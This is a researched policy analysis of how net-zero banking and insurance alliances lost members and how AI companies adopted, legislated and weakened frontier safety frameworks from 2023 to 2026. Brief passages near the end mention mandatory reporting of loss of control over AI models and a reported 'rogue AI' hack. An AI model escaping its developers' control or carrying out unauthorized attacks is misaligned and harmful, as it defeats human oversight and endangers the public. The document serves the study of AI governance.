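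Established safety rules shared across an industry can survive competition. Many American states opened electricity generation to competition from the late 1990s, and INPO was still inspecting every nuclear plant more than a decade later. Aircraft makers and airlines also compete hard, yet major accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, even as airlines made at least ten times as many flights. In aviation, however, a government agency oversees safety, so a company can't gain an advantage by opting out.

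Offshore oil offers a rough test of how much such oversight matters. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. The commission attributed the gap to differences in regulation and safety culture. Those companies competed with each other in both regions, so competition alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

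## How the climate alliances of banks and insurers fell apart

No nuclear utility ever left INPO, partly because a utility that left could have lost its insurance. Banks and insurers that joined two climate alliances in 2021 faced the opposite pressure, as American state officials threatened to penalize them for staying. The Net-Zero Insurance Alliance lost about half of its members in nine weeks in 2023. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began losing its largest members in December 2024 and closed ten months later. Most companies announced when they were leaving, so the departures can be traced almost day by day.

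### What the members promised

In April 2021, 43 banks founded the banking alliance, hosted by the UN Environment Programme's finance initiative (UNEP FI). Members promised to bring the emissions linked to their loans and investments to net zero by 2050, with any remaining emissions balanced by removals from the atmosphere. Each bank had 18 months to set targets for 2030 and 2050, and within 36 months its targets had to cover most of nine polluting sectors, such as coal, cement, and oil and gas. It also had to publish its emissions every year.

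By late 2024, the alliance had 145 members in 44 countries. According to UNEP FI, they held $74 trillion, or 41% of the world's banking assets, and more than half had set sector targets for 2030 consistent with limiting global warming to 1.5°C. No bank had such a target when the alliance began.

Eight European companies founded the insurance alliance in 2021: Allianz, AXA, Aviva, Generali, Munich Re, SCOR, Swiss Re and Zurich. Members promised net-zero emissions by 2050 from the businesses they insured. Membership peaked at 30 in March 2023 (Dyson, 2023), but no American insurer ever joined (Wilkes, 2023). In January 2023, the alliance gave members six months to set their first targets but let them choose what the targets were.

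### Fifteen insurers in nine weeks

Munich Re was the first to leave the alliance, on 31 March 2023, citing "material antitrust risks". Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and Munich Re thought the alliance's members held too much of the insurance market to set climate policy together without risking a violation. Zurich left within a week (PropertyCasualty360, 2023), and Hannover Re followed on 19 April. A Canadian insurer, Beneva, joined the day after Hannover Re left, bringing membership to 28.

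On 15 May, the attorneys general of 23 Republican-run states wrote to the alliance's members, asking for documents and threatening legal action. They claimed that the alliance was pushing up prices. In its announcement of the letter, the office of the Utah Attorney General (2023) cited the earlier exits of Munich Re and Zurich as signs that insurers were realizing how problematic membership was.

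Swiss Re left about a week later. Allianz and AXA, which chaired the alliance, left on 25 May. Twelve members left in the 18 days from the letter to 2 June, ten times the rate of the 45 days before the letter, when three left. Of the eight founders, only Aviva and Generali remained. The alliance closed in 2024, according to Jessop (2025).

### Banks leave country by country

Two small banks left the banking alliance in early 2023, but no run of exits followed. According to Rives (2024), Germany's GLS left because of a report that 72% of members were still financing fossil-fuel projects in Africa, and Britain's OakNorth said it had too few staff to keep up all its climate memberships.

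On 6 December 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the presidential election, Goldman Sachs became the first large American bank to leave the Net-Zero Banking Alliance. Wells Fargo followed 14 days later. Citigroup and Bank of America left on 31 December and Morgan Stanley on 2 January 2025, according to ClimaTalk's *Dropouts*. JPMorgan Chase had left by 7 January. These six banks held nearly $15 trillion and made up about 8% of the global banking market, according to Trellis.

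| Country | Members in late 2024 | Large banks that left | First exit | Last exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 9 | 6 | 6 December 2024 | By 7 January 2025 |
| Canada | 8 | 6 | Mid-January | By 31 January |
| Japan | 6 | At least 4 | 4 March | 25 March |
| United Kingdom | 11 | 2 | 11 July | 1 August |
| Switzerland | 5 | 1 | 7 August | 7 August |

Banks from the same country left close together, and the gaps between countries tended to grow. Five Canadian banks left within two weeks of JPMorgan's exit, according to BankTrack (2025), a group that campaigns on bank lending. Sumitomo Mitsui, the first Japanese bank to leave, did so about a month after the last of the big Canadian banks. HSBC, the first British bank to leave during this run, left 15 weeks after Norinchukin, another Japanese bank.

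Some members never publicly wavered in their support. Three small American banks were still in the alliance after the six large ones left. In August 2025, the Dutch banks ING and ABN AMRO, the Swedish banks Swedbank and SEB, and Denmark's Danske Bank said they still supported it, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Net zero was already part of European Union law, so these banks faced less political risk at home.

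At that point the alliance still had 125 members, only 14% fewer than at its height, but its members' combined assets had fallen about 45%, from $74 trillion to $41 trillion. Even if part of that drop comes from differences in how or when the alliance measured assets, the number of members greatly understates how much the alliance had shrunk.

On 27 August, the alliance paused its work while members voted on whether to end membership altogether. They voted to end it, and the alliance closed on 3 October. ESG Dive (2025) reported that a new version of the alliance's guidance no longer mentioned the alliance or its signatories.

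### How membership became a liability

Texas Senate Bill 13 barred the state's public bodies from doing business with companies that boycotted oil and gas. In October 2023, Attorney General Ken Paxton began reviewing whether membership of the banking alliance counted as a boycott. The banks stood to lose their role in selling bonds for Texas cities and other public bodies, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Wall Street Banks Cleared by Texas AG After Leaving NZBA* (2025). Paxton closed the reviews when the banks left the alliance.

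Other states investigated the six large American banks for possible breaches of antitrust and consumer protection law. Leaving the alliance wasn't enough to end the investigation. In March 2025, Tennessee and 17 other states, including Texas, dropped it for Wells Fargo alone. According to the Tennessee Attorney General's *TN Attorney General Skrmetti and Coalition Score Victory for Consumer Choice* (2025), only Wells Fargo had both left the alliance and publicly abandoned its climate targets.

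The antitrust case against the alliances was never clearly strong. Three weeks after the letter to insurers, federal antitrust officials had not taken a position on net-zero alliances, according to S&P Global. Dave Jones, a former insurance commissioner of California, told Wilkes that the accusations had no merit, and some insurers' own lawyers had assured them they were not breaking the law. But an investigation can be expensive even for a company that expects to win, and the states regulate insurers directly. Industry sources told Wilkes that similar threats in 2023 did not drive out banks because banks answer mainly to federal regulators.

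Munich Re's argument also suggests that antitrust risk grows with a coalition's share of the market. This is a problem for any voluntary commitment that needs most of an industry to take part, including one among AI developers. But each exit should then have lowered the antitrust risk for the insurers that stayed. Instead they left faster, so market share can't fully explain the exits.

### Imitation or a shared shock

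The exits resemble the threshold model in reverse, with members leaving once enough others have left. But a shock that hits every member at once can also cause a run of exits, and the dates alone can't distinguish the two. Suppose three banks leave in January, February and March. If they are imitating one another, persuading the January bank to stay would keep all three. If they are reacting to the same threat and their boards decide at different speeds, the other two would leave even if the January bank stayed.

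The best test of whether exits spread by imitation would be a large member leaving for a reason no other member shared. If others followed, imitation would be the likely cause. GLS and OakNorth left for reasons of this kind without setting off a wave of exits, but both banks were small. Their example suggests only that a small member's departure is not enough to start one.

Another approach is to compare members that were more exposed to the shock with those that were less exposed. The American election changed the outlook for all the large American banks at once, and all six left within about nine weeks. Paxton's review had been open for more than a year before the election, and none of them had left. According to the Southeast Texas Record, he urged Wells Fargo in August 2024 to leave, but it stayed until December. This timing suggests that the election was a shared cause, although the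 inauguration on 20 January also gave every bank the same reason to act quickly.

Exposure to the threat from American states explains the insurers' exits less well. Most of the insurers that left had large American businesses, but the last to leave before June included firms with hardly any. Wilkes reports that these exits, and those of insurers whose lawyers had cleared them, unnerved the remaining members, who held calls that week to decide what to do. However, the approaching deadline for setting targets affected every insurer and could have led some to leave without imitating others.

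Some companies said that others' exits had influenced them. Banking Dive reported Barclays as saying that "with the departure of most of the global banks", the alliance could no longer support its plans. HSBC (2025) said it was leaving "like many of our global peers". Such statements are weak evidence of influence on their own, because pointing to other banks is less embarrassing than admitting to political pressure, and Barclays was among the companies under review in Texas. But Barclays was evidently comparing itself with other global banks rather than the whole membership, since nearly nine in ten members were still in the alliance.

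Each exit may also have made the next one easier. European executives had valued the alliance for its access to other banks, which was worth less with every departure. Leaving also attracted less attention once others had done it. According to an anonymous source quoted in Insurance Journal, BNP Paribas, the EU's largest bank by assets, had doubts about its membership by June 2025 but did not want to make headlines by quitting. HSBC lost several environmentally minded customers after it left.

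Two studies of share prices add some evidence. Hartanto and colleagues examined 102 listed banks between December 2024 and August 2025. On average, the share prices of banks that left showed no unusual change, but on several exit dates the shares of banks still in the alliance fell. The researchers conclude that investors saw membership as more costly once the alliance began to lose credibility, which would have to be true for exits to spread by imitation. But the remaining banks' shares may instead have fallen because the exits alerted investors to the strength of the political pressure. Investors tended to react better to exits by American banks, which fits a shock that was strongest in the United States.

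In *The rise and demise of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance*, Yildirim and Vanwalleghem (2026) found that founding members' share prices fell by about 2% when they joined, while later signings and exits had no significant effect. They suggest that investors first saw the promises as credible and costly, then stopped believing in them. Because the study measures what investors thought, it can't show whether one bank's exit caused another's.

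Other shared causes are possible. A person familiar with Goldman's decision told Bloomberg that new reporting rules, especially in the EU, were the main motive (*Goldman Decides to Leave World's Top Climate Alliance for Banks*, 2024). Changemakr Asia puts more weight on fossil fuel profits. However, the six large American banks' financing of oil, gas and coal projects was 25% lower in the first seven months of 2025 than a year earlier, so a boom in that business is unlikely to be why they left.

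Both explanations are likely to be partly right. The election and the threats from state officials probably started the American exits, which then gave banks in places where the threats mattered less a weaker reason to stay. In the threshold model, the shock made some banks leave outright and raised the thresholds of others. Imitation most plausibly explains the later exits, especially that of Barclays, and is least needed to explain the first six.

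### Whether weaker rules kept members in

In 2024, members voted to keep the 1.5°C goal, with targets for 2030 and 2050 (UNEP FI, 2024). After American, Canadian and Japanese banks left, the remaining members loosened the rules in April 2025. Well over two-thirds of them voted, and more than 90% of those who voted were in favor, according to The Star's *Bank climate group backs strategy shift* (2025).

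Global Trade Review's *Net Zero Banking Alliance backpedals on climate goals* reports that the alliance's new rules only "recommended" that banks set targets, whereas the old rules said they "shall" do so. The temperature goal became "well below" 2°C, with 1.5°C as an aspiration. ABN AMRO, a member, noted in *NZBA loosens climate ambitions* that the alliance also dropped the 18-month deadline, the dates for phasing out coal, and the duty to explain any failure to comply. One hope was that banks in China and India, which had found the old goal too strict, would now join.

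Members kept leaving after the change. Triodos, a Dutch bank that specializes in sustainable lending, left the same day because it thought the rules had become too weak. HSBC, Barclays and UBS left within four months. The alliance's membership fell from more than 130 in early March to 125 in mid-August.

The looser rules may still have delayed some exits, since nearly three months passed between the vote and HSBC's departure. The Japan Times (2025) reported that some banks had wanted more freedom over their targets. But the Texas review concerned membership itself, so easier targets did not address the reason for it. Looser rules also gave the most committed banks less reason to stay, because membership no longer proved much about a bank's climate policy.

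### Targets after the exits

Most companies that left said they would keep their own climate goals. Barclays kept its ambition to reach net zero by 2050, its targets for the emissions it finances, and its goal of arranging $1 trillion of sustainable finance by 2030, according to ESG Today's *Barclays Exits Net Zero Banking Alliance* (2025). Sumitomo Mitsui and Norinchukin also said they would keep their commitments. SCOR announced new limits on insuring gas fields and Arctic drilling on the day it left the insurance alliance. Several insurers, including Munich Re and Allianz, stayed in a separate alliance that covered their investments. Munich Re said the antitrust risk was lower there because the alliance's members held a much smaller share of the relevant market.

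By March 2025, Wells Fargo was the only one of the six large American banks to have publicly dropped its 2030 targets for particular sectors and its 2050 goal for the emissions it finances. The other five remained under investigation because they kept theirs, so their choice is better evidence of commitment than a reassuring statement made on the day a bank left its alliance.

It is less informative about whether the banks will meet those targets. Former members can revise their targets without breaking any shared rule, and no alliance now requires them to report progress each year. Lending figures are also hard to interpret. Lisa Sachs of Columbia University told Insurance Journal that financial institutions "follow markets — they don't create them", and low oil prices can reduce fossil-fuel lending regardless of what a bank has promised.

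The guidance outlasted the alliance. UNEP FI was still publishing advice for banks in November 2026, and it credits these resources with helping almost 150 banks set more than 500 sector-specific targets. The guidance is optional and open to any bank.

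## How safety frameworks spread among AI companies, 2023 to 2026

One AI company had published a safety framework by September 2023, and twelve had by December 2025. The first framework came two months after companies made looser promises to the White House. As with the banks' exits from their alliance, the dates help separate companies that followed their rivals from companies that responded to the same deadline or law.

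### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI) signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to search their models for dangerous behavior and let outsiders do the same, to share information about risks, and to report publicly on what their models could do. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model.

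The July 2023 version of the White House voluntary commitments covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a company whose models were behind the leading ones had promised very little. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best. The companies said they would follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

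The White House set up no way to check whether companies kept their voluntary commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for evidence that each of the 16 companies had met them by the end of 2024. They counted only evidence that the companies themselves had published. Two researchers independently scored each company on each item. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

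The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best, meeting 25 of the 30 items (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, met four items (13%).

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| Signed in July 2024 | 1 | 13.3% |
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum | 6 | 74.4% |
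| Companies outside the Forum | 10 | 40.7% |

The September group scored well below the July group, much as late joiners did less than early ones in the electric utilities' Climate Challenge. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues doubt that the July group's head start explains the gap. They suggest that the July companies' business practices already fitted the commitments better.

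Inflection was the only July signatory outside the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier safety. It signed as early as the Forum's six members but scored 37%, below the September average. It is only one company, but its score suggests that the type of company mattered more than the date of signing.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none got full marks. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, and the scores it reports for individual companies fit the lower figure. Some companies may have good security that they prefer not to describe, since details could help a thief. Only one of the eight commitments involved publishing anything, so a low score may mean that a company neglected a commitment or only that it didn't disclose its work.

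A high score can also be misleading. The average for labeling AI-generated images and audio was 92%, partly because half of the companies made no models that produce either and passed automatically. The other eight averaged 84%.

All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they had a commercial reason to do anyway because it helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement to share non-public information with the government. The study has no scores from before July 2023, so it can't show how much the commitments changed what companies did.

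### From one framework to twelve

METR proposed the idea of a safety framework in 2023. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, according to METR's *Published company policies*. OpenAI followed in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

Governments also wanted access to the models themselves. At a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, four developers agreed to let officials test models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had not yet given that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

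The next summit, in Seoul, opened on 21 May 2024, a few days after Google DeepMind published its framework. Sixteen companies agreed there to publish their own frameworks before a third summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The UK government announced that they had also promised, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't sufficiently reduce. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia signed later. According to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the UK government was still adding names on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit.

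| Date | Event | Companies with a published framework |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven companies sign the White House commitments | 0 |
| September 2023 | Eight more sign; Anthropic publishes its framework | 1 |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes | 2 |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes; sixteen companies sign at Seoul | 3 |
| February 2025 | Deadline for the Seoul signatories | At least 8 |
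| December 2025 | METR's survey | 12 |

The February figure comes from a METR list dated 8 February 2025, though METR may have added names later. The list included Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. By December, METR's survey also covered Cohere, Magic, Naver and Nvidia.

Besides IBM and Samsung, whose documents covered other matters, METR lists six Seoul signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Ten of the sixteen original signatories and two of the four later ones kept the promise, so the later group did not do clearly worse.

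Nationality made a bigger difference. Nine of the eleven American signatories published frameworks, compared with three of the nine from other countries: Cohere (Canada), G42 (United Arab Emirates) and Naver (South Korea). None of the three Chinese signatories published one.

METR's count of twelve is the latest to cover all the signatories. It excludes the framework that Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed Chinese institute, published in July 2025, because the institute had not signed at Seoul. The Future of Life Institute checked nine companies in June 2026 and found frameworks at five: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. All five were already on METR's February 2025 list, and none of the other four had added a framework in the sixteen months since.

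### What the twelve frameworks contain

The frameworks differ greatly in content, which a simple count does not show. METR looked for nine common elements, such as a level of capability at which stronger safeguards become necessary, conditions for halting a release, and a schedule for testing. Six companies' frameworks have all nine: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nvidia's and Naver's have five, and Cohere's has four. Those three companies set no capability levels that would trigger stronger safeguards, which is the central idea of the earliest frameworks. Excluding them would reduce the count to nine companies.

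A more critical study from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the same twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

The researchers also worked out what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

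| Area | Median company | Best practice from any company |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audits. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, which makes it hard to tell whether a company has broken its commitments.

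The scores are low partly because the standard comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which had decades to learn from accidents. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI companies have had only a few years. They also scored written commitments, so a company with good but unwritten practices would score badly. But the 54% figure doesn't depend on what older industries have achieved, because each practice behind it has already been adopted by at least one AI company.

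In a table on the Seoul commitments, the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed Anthropic and xAI as having substantially implemented their frameworks, based on the companies' survey responses. It listed OpenAI's implementation as in progress and couldn't tell how far Google DeepMind and Meta had got. By July 2026, the Institute's reviewers were criticizing xAI for having no procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions. Both assessments could be accurate, since a company can fully implement a framework with few requirements.

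The reviewers graded Anthropic's framework B-, OpenAI's C+, Google DeepMind's C, Meta's C- and xAI's D. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no frameworks but each got a D- for signing commitments and having safety teams. The reviewers thus gave a weak framework only slightly more credit than no framework.

### Chinese developers and their own pledges

Chinese companies have signed more pledges than the Seoul record shows. In December 2024, 17 of them signed safety commitments organized by China's AI Industry Alliance. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* lists 01.AI, Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, MiniMax, Tencent and Zhipu among the signatories. Singer (2025) saw a surprising consensus between leading developers in China and the United States, because the Chinese text resembled the Seoul commitments.

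The pledge's organizers issued a new version at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. It added international cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks, according to Secrss (2025), and the state research institute behind the pledge planned to follow up through disclosure and testing. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that DeepSeek was missing from this second round.

Despite these pledges, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had not published frameworks by June 2026. One explanation is that Chinese developers look to their government for safety rules and see little point in writing their own. The Future of Life Institute thought the three companies' ratings owed more to Chinese rules than to their own initiative, and urged them to do more safety research rather than simply defer to regulation.

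A company can take precautions without a framework, so a count of frameworks leaves some precautions out. Z.ai had broken its Seoul promise to publish a framework. But when it announced a new model, GLM-5.3, in August 2026, it held back the weights for two weeks for safety evaluations, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). This delay is the kind of step that frameworks are supposed to produce, and it matters because a developer can't recall weights once people have downloaded them.

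### Whether adoption tipped

The timing of adoption fits the Paris deadline better than it fits rivals' moves, although the totals resemble the start of a tipping process, with three adopters in the first nine months and at least eight by the seventeenth. METR's first comparison of frameworks, in August 2024, covered three. Its February 2025 list added Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, all of which had promised at Seoul to publish by that month. Meta could have followed Anthropic's example at any time in the previous 17 months, or OpenAI's in the previous 14.

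OpenAI is the company most likely to have published its safety framework in response to a rival. It did so three months after Anthropic, before any summit had set a deadline. But both companies had signed the White House commitments in July 2023 and faced the same public debate about AI risk, so OpenAI might have written its framework without Anthropic's example.

Early adopters may have influenced other companies indirectly, by giving governments an example of what to ask for. At the Seoul summit, governments asked sixteen companies to publish safety frameworks, which three of them had already done. Three of sixteen is 19%, and no minority that small changed the norm in Centola's naming game. The governments' request may have compensated for the small number of early adopters, just as the opinion poll helped groups in Andreoni's color game. A common deadline gave each company reason to expect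 that others would publish at about the same time, which meant that few had to go first.

Adoption then stalled. If publishing had become clearly worthwhile once twelve companies had done it, the remaining signatories should have followed. By the time of METR's December 2025 survey, eight signatories still had not published and were ten months past the deadline, and most had faced no penalty beyond some unfavorable publicity. Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud compete without a framework, so it is hard to say that the whole industry expects one.

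The practice may have passed a tipping point among American developers. All five in the Future of Life Institute's index have frameworks, while none of the other four companies do. If companies compare themselves with domestic rivals, an American company would stand out for lacking a framework and a Chinese company for publishing one. This split could occur even if the thresholds in the two countries were identical, because each company counts different competitors.

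Frameworks also spread easily because each company writes its own and can promise as little as it likes. Stelling's scores suggest that companies copied the idea of a framework more readily than the measures in their rivals' frameworks. The median company could have tripled its score by adopting measures that its rivals had already published. The fact that twelve companies adopted frameworks is therefore weak evidence that a more expensive practice, such as independent audits, would spread in the same way.

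Publication dates also don't show when work on a framework began, which may have been long before. A company that published in February 2025 might have begun drafting when Anthropic published, when it signed at Seoul, or when its lawyers first read a draft bill. As with the banks, a better test would be a company that changed course after a rival did, with no shared deadline or law to explain the change.

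### How laws turned frameworks into duties

Since 2025, the European Union and three American states have written safety frameworks into law.

| Law | Duty concerning frameworks | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Companies that sign the code give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria | In force since August 2025 |
| California, Senate Bill 53 | Large developers publish a framework and follow it | In force since 1 January 2026 |
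| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers publish a framework and register with the state | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, Senate Bill 315 | Covers frameworks, transparency and incident reports | Starts in 2027 |

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm. It set August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could start fining companies that break these duties. Signing the code of practice is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognized way to show that they are complying with the Act. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk, which goes beyond what most companies had done on their own.

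Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the framework duty. The Act still applies to both companies, and a company that doesn't sign the code must show in some other way that it complies. Meta had already published a framework when it refused to sign.

Unlike Meta, Mistral signed the code but had no public framework in June 2026. The code requires companies to send their frameworks to the AI Office, so EU officials may have seen a Mistral framework that outsiders have not. As more of this reporting moves to regulators, counts of public documents will miss more of what companies have written.

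California's law requires the companies it covers to publish their safety frameworks. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that it covers five to eight companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers, with revenue of $500 million.

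The New York law uses the same cut-offs for computing power and revenue as California's. The state opened a registration website on 10 November 2026, and a week later its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

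Developers will also have to report critical safety incidents to New York State within 72 hours, including any loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), so rivals can't use that law to learn from them.

### Whether the practice or the law came first

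Judging by the dates, lawmakers seem to have adopted a practice that companies had already established. At least eight companies had frameworks by early 2025, months before California passed its law that September. The law comes close to making the Seoul promise compulsory, since it still lets companies decide most of what their frameworks contain. If Brookings is right that the law covers no more than eight companies, at least four of the twelve with frameworks fall outside it, and fear of that particular law can't explain why they published.

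But companies had expected some kind of law from the start. The White House commitments were explicitly meant to last only until regulation arrived. In 2024, the EU adopted its AI Act and California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, a bill on frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and appointed a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for a milder bill, Senate Bill 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called the new bill much narrower than its predecessor. A company that published a framework in this period could have hoped to make a strict law look unnecessary, or to have its own approach written into a mild one.

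Companies also influenced the law directly. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that industry lobbying weakened Senate Bill 53 before it passed. The law therefore resembles existing practice partly because of the companies' own influence, so the resemblance is poor evidence that lawmakers simply recognized a good idea.

Later changes to the frameworks make it easier to separate the two explanations. The Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Anthropic issued four versions of its policy from September 2023 to the end of 2025, then four more between February and May 2026, soon after California's law took effect. But AI models were also improving quickly in those months, which could have prompted revisions without any law.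 A new version can also weaken a framework.

The prospect of regulation probably helped to produce the first frameworks, but a summit deadline had more influence on when most companies published theirs. The laws then gave companies that already had frameworks reasons to expand them. By June 2026, the laws had not led any of the four companies in the Institute's index without a public framework to publish one. Their clearest effect is that a large developer in California can no longer withdraw its framework altogether, in the way that the banks left their alliance.

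Laws modeled on existing practice can also have the same gaps. In September 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that Senate Bill 53 had not covered a hack involving OpenAI's technology. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, said settling for the narrower law had been a mistake. California's attorney general and a state senator have since introduced a bill that would set "speed limits" on AI development (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, 2026).

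## When AI companies weakened or broke their own commitments

A company can do less than its published safety framework promised. It may have included a clause that lets it relax its rules if a rival is careless. It may also rewrite the policy, interpret an unclear sentence in its own favor, or miss a deadline without comment. The method matters because rivals can react only if they know the company has weakened or broken its commitment.

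### Clauses tied to rivals' conduct

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause about rivals to its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework sorts dangerous models into two levels. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI promises adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one.

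The new clause applies if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements for that type of capability, but only if it has rigorously confirmed what the rival did and judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to prove it.

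The argument for the clause is that one company's safeguards achieve less once the same dangerous help is available elsewhere. If a rival already sells a model that will help anyone attack a power grid, OpenAI prevents fewer attacks by making its model refuse. But a second model without safeguards could reach people who don't use the first, or be better at the task. According to Fortune (2025), critics of the new framework objected to this clause in particular.

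OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the careless rival still allows a large drop in safeguards. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and the rival at 2, OpenAI could drop to 3 and keep its promise. If every developer had the same clause, each could drop to just above the least careful company in the industry. The condition about overall risk might prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

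OpenAI has promised to announce any retreat under this clause, so rivals would be unlikely to miss one. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, also considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but it doesn't promise a separate announcement when the risk from other companies' models affects the decision.

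Anthropic had a similar clause earlier. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes a footnote from the October 2024 version of the company's framework that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would also have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. In February 2025, Google DeepMind also wrote that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

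These commitments hold only under a very demanding condition. In an industry of six companies, if a developer may relax its commitments as soon as one rival is careless, they bind it only while all five rivals are careful.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic went further in February 2026 by removing the best-known promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy. When it published the first version in September 2023, Anthropic said the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its safety procedures fell behind its models. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

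Under the version in force from May 2025, if a model needed stricter safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same level of protection. If no such measures were adequate, it would withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security against theft, delete the model's weights. It would also pause training any equally capable model until the stricter security was in place.

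The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic states that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix sets out what the company will do in three situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
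|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead in building a "highly capable" model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make that strong argument | To match or exceed their safeguards, delaying if necessary |
| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

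A model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

In the appendix, Anthropic does not promise to delay in a close race where at least one competitor is careless, a situation it considers likely enough to prepare for. In the threshold model, a company that had promised to stop alone would now stop only if every serious competitor did too. The change is smaller than it looks because the 2024 footnote had already given Anthropic an exception.

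The new policy also adds duties. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, set public safety goals, and grade its own progress toward them. If it justifies going ahead mainly by pointing to the risks that rivals already create, it needs approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission. Outside experts must review a risk report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed significant information from the public version.

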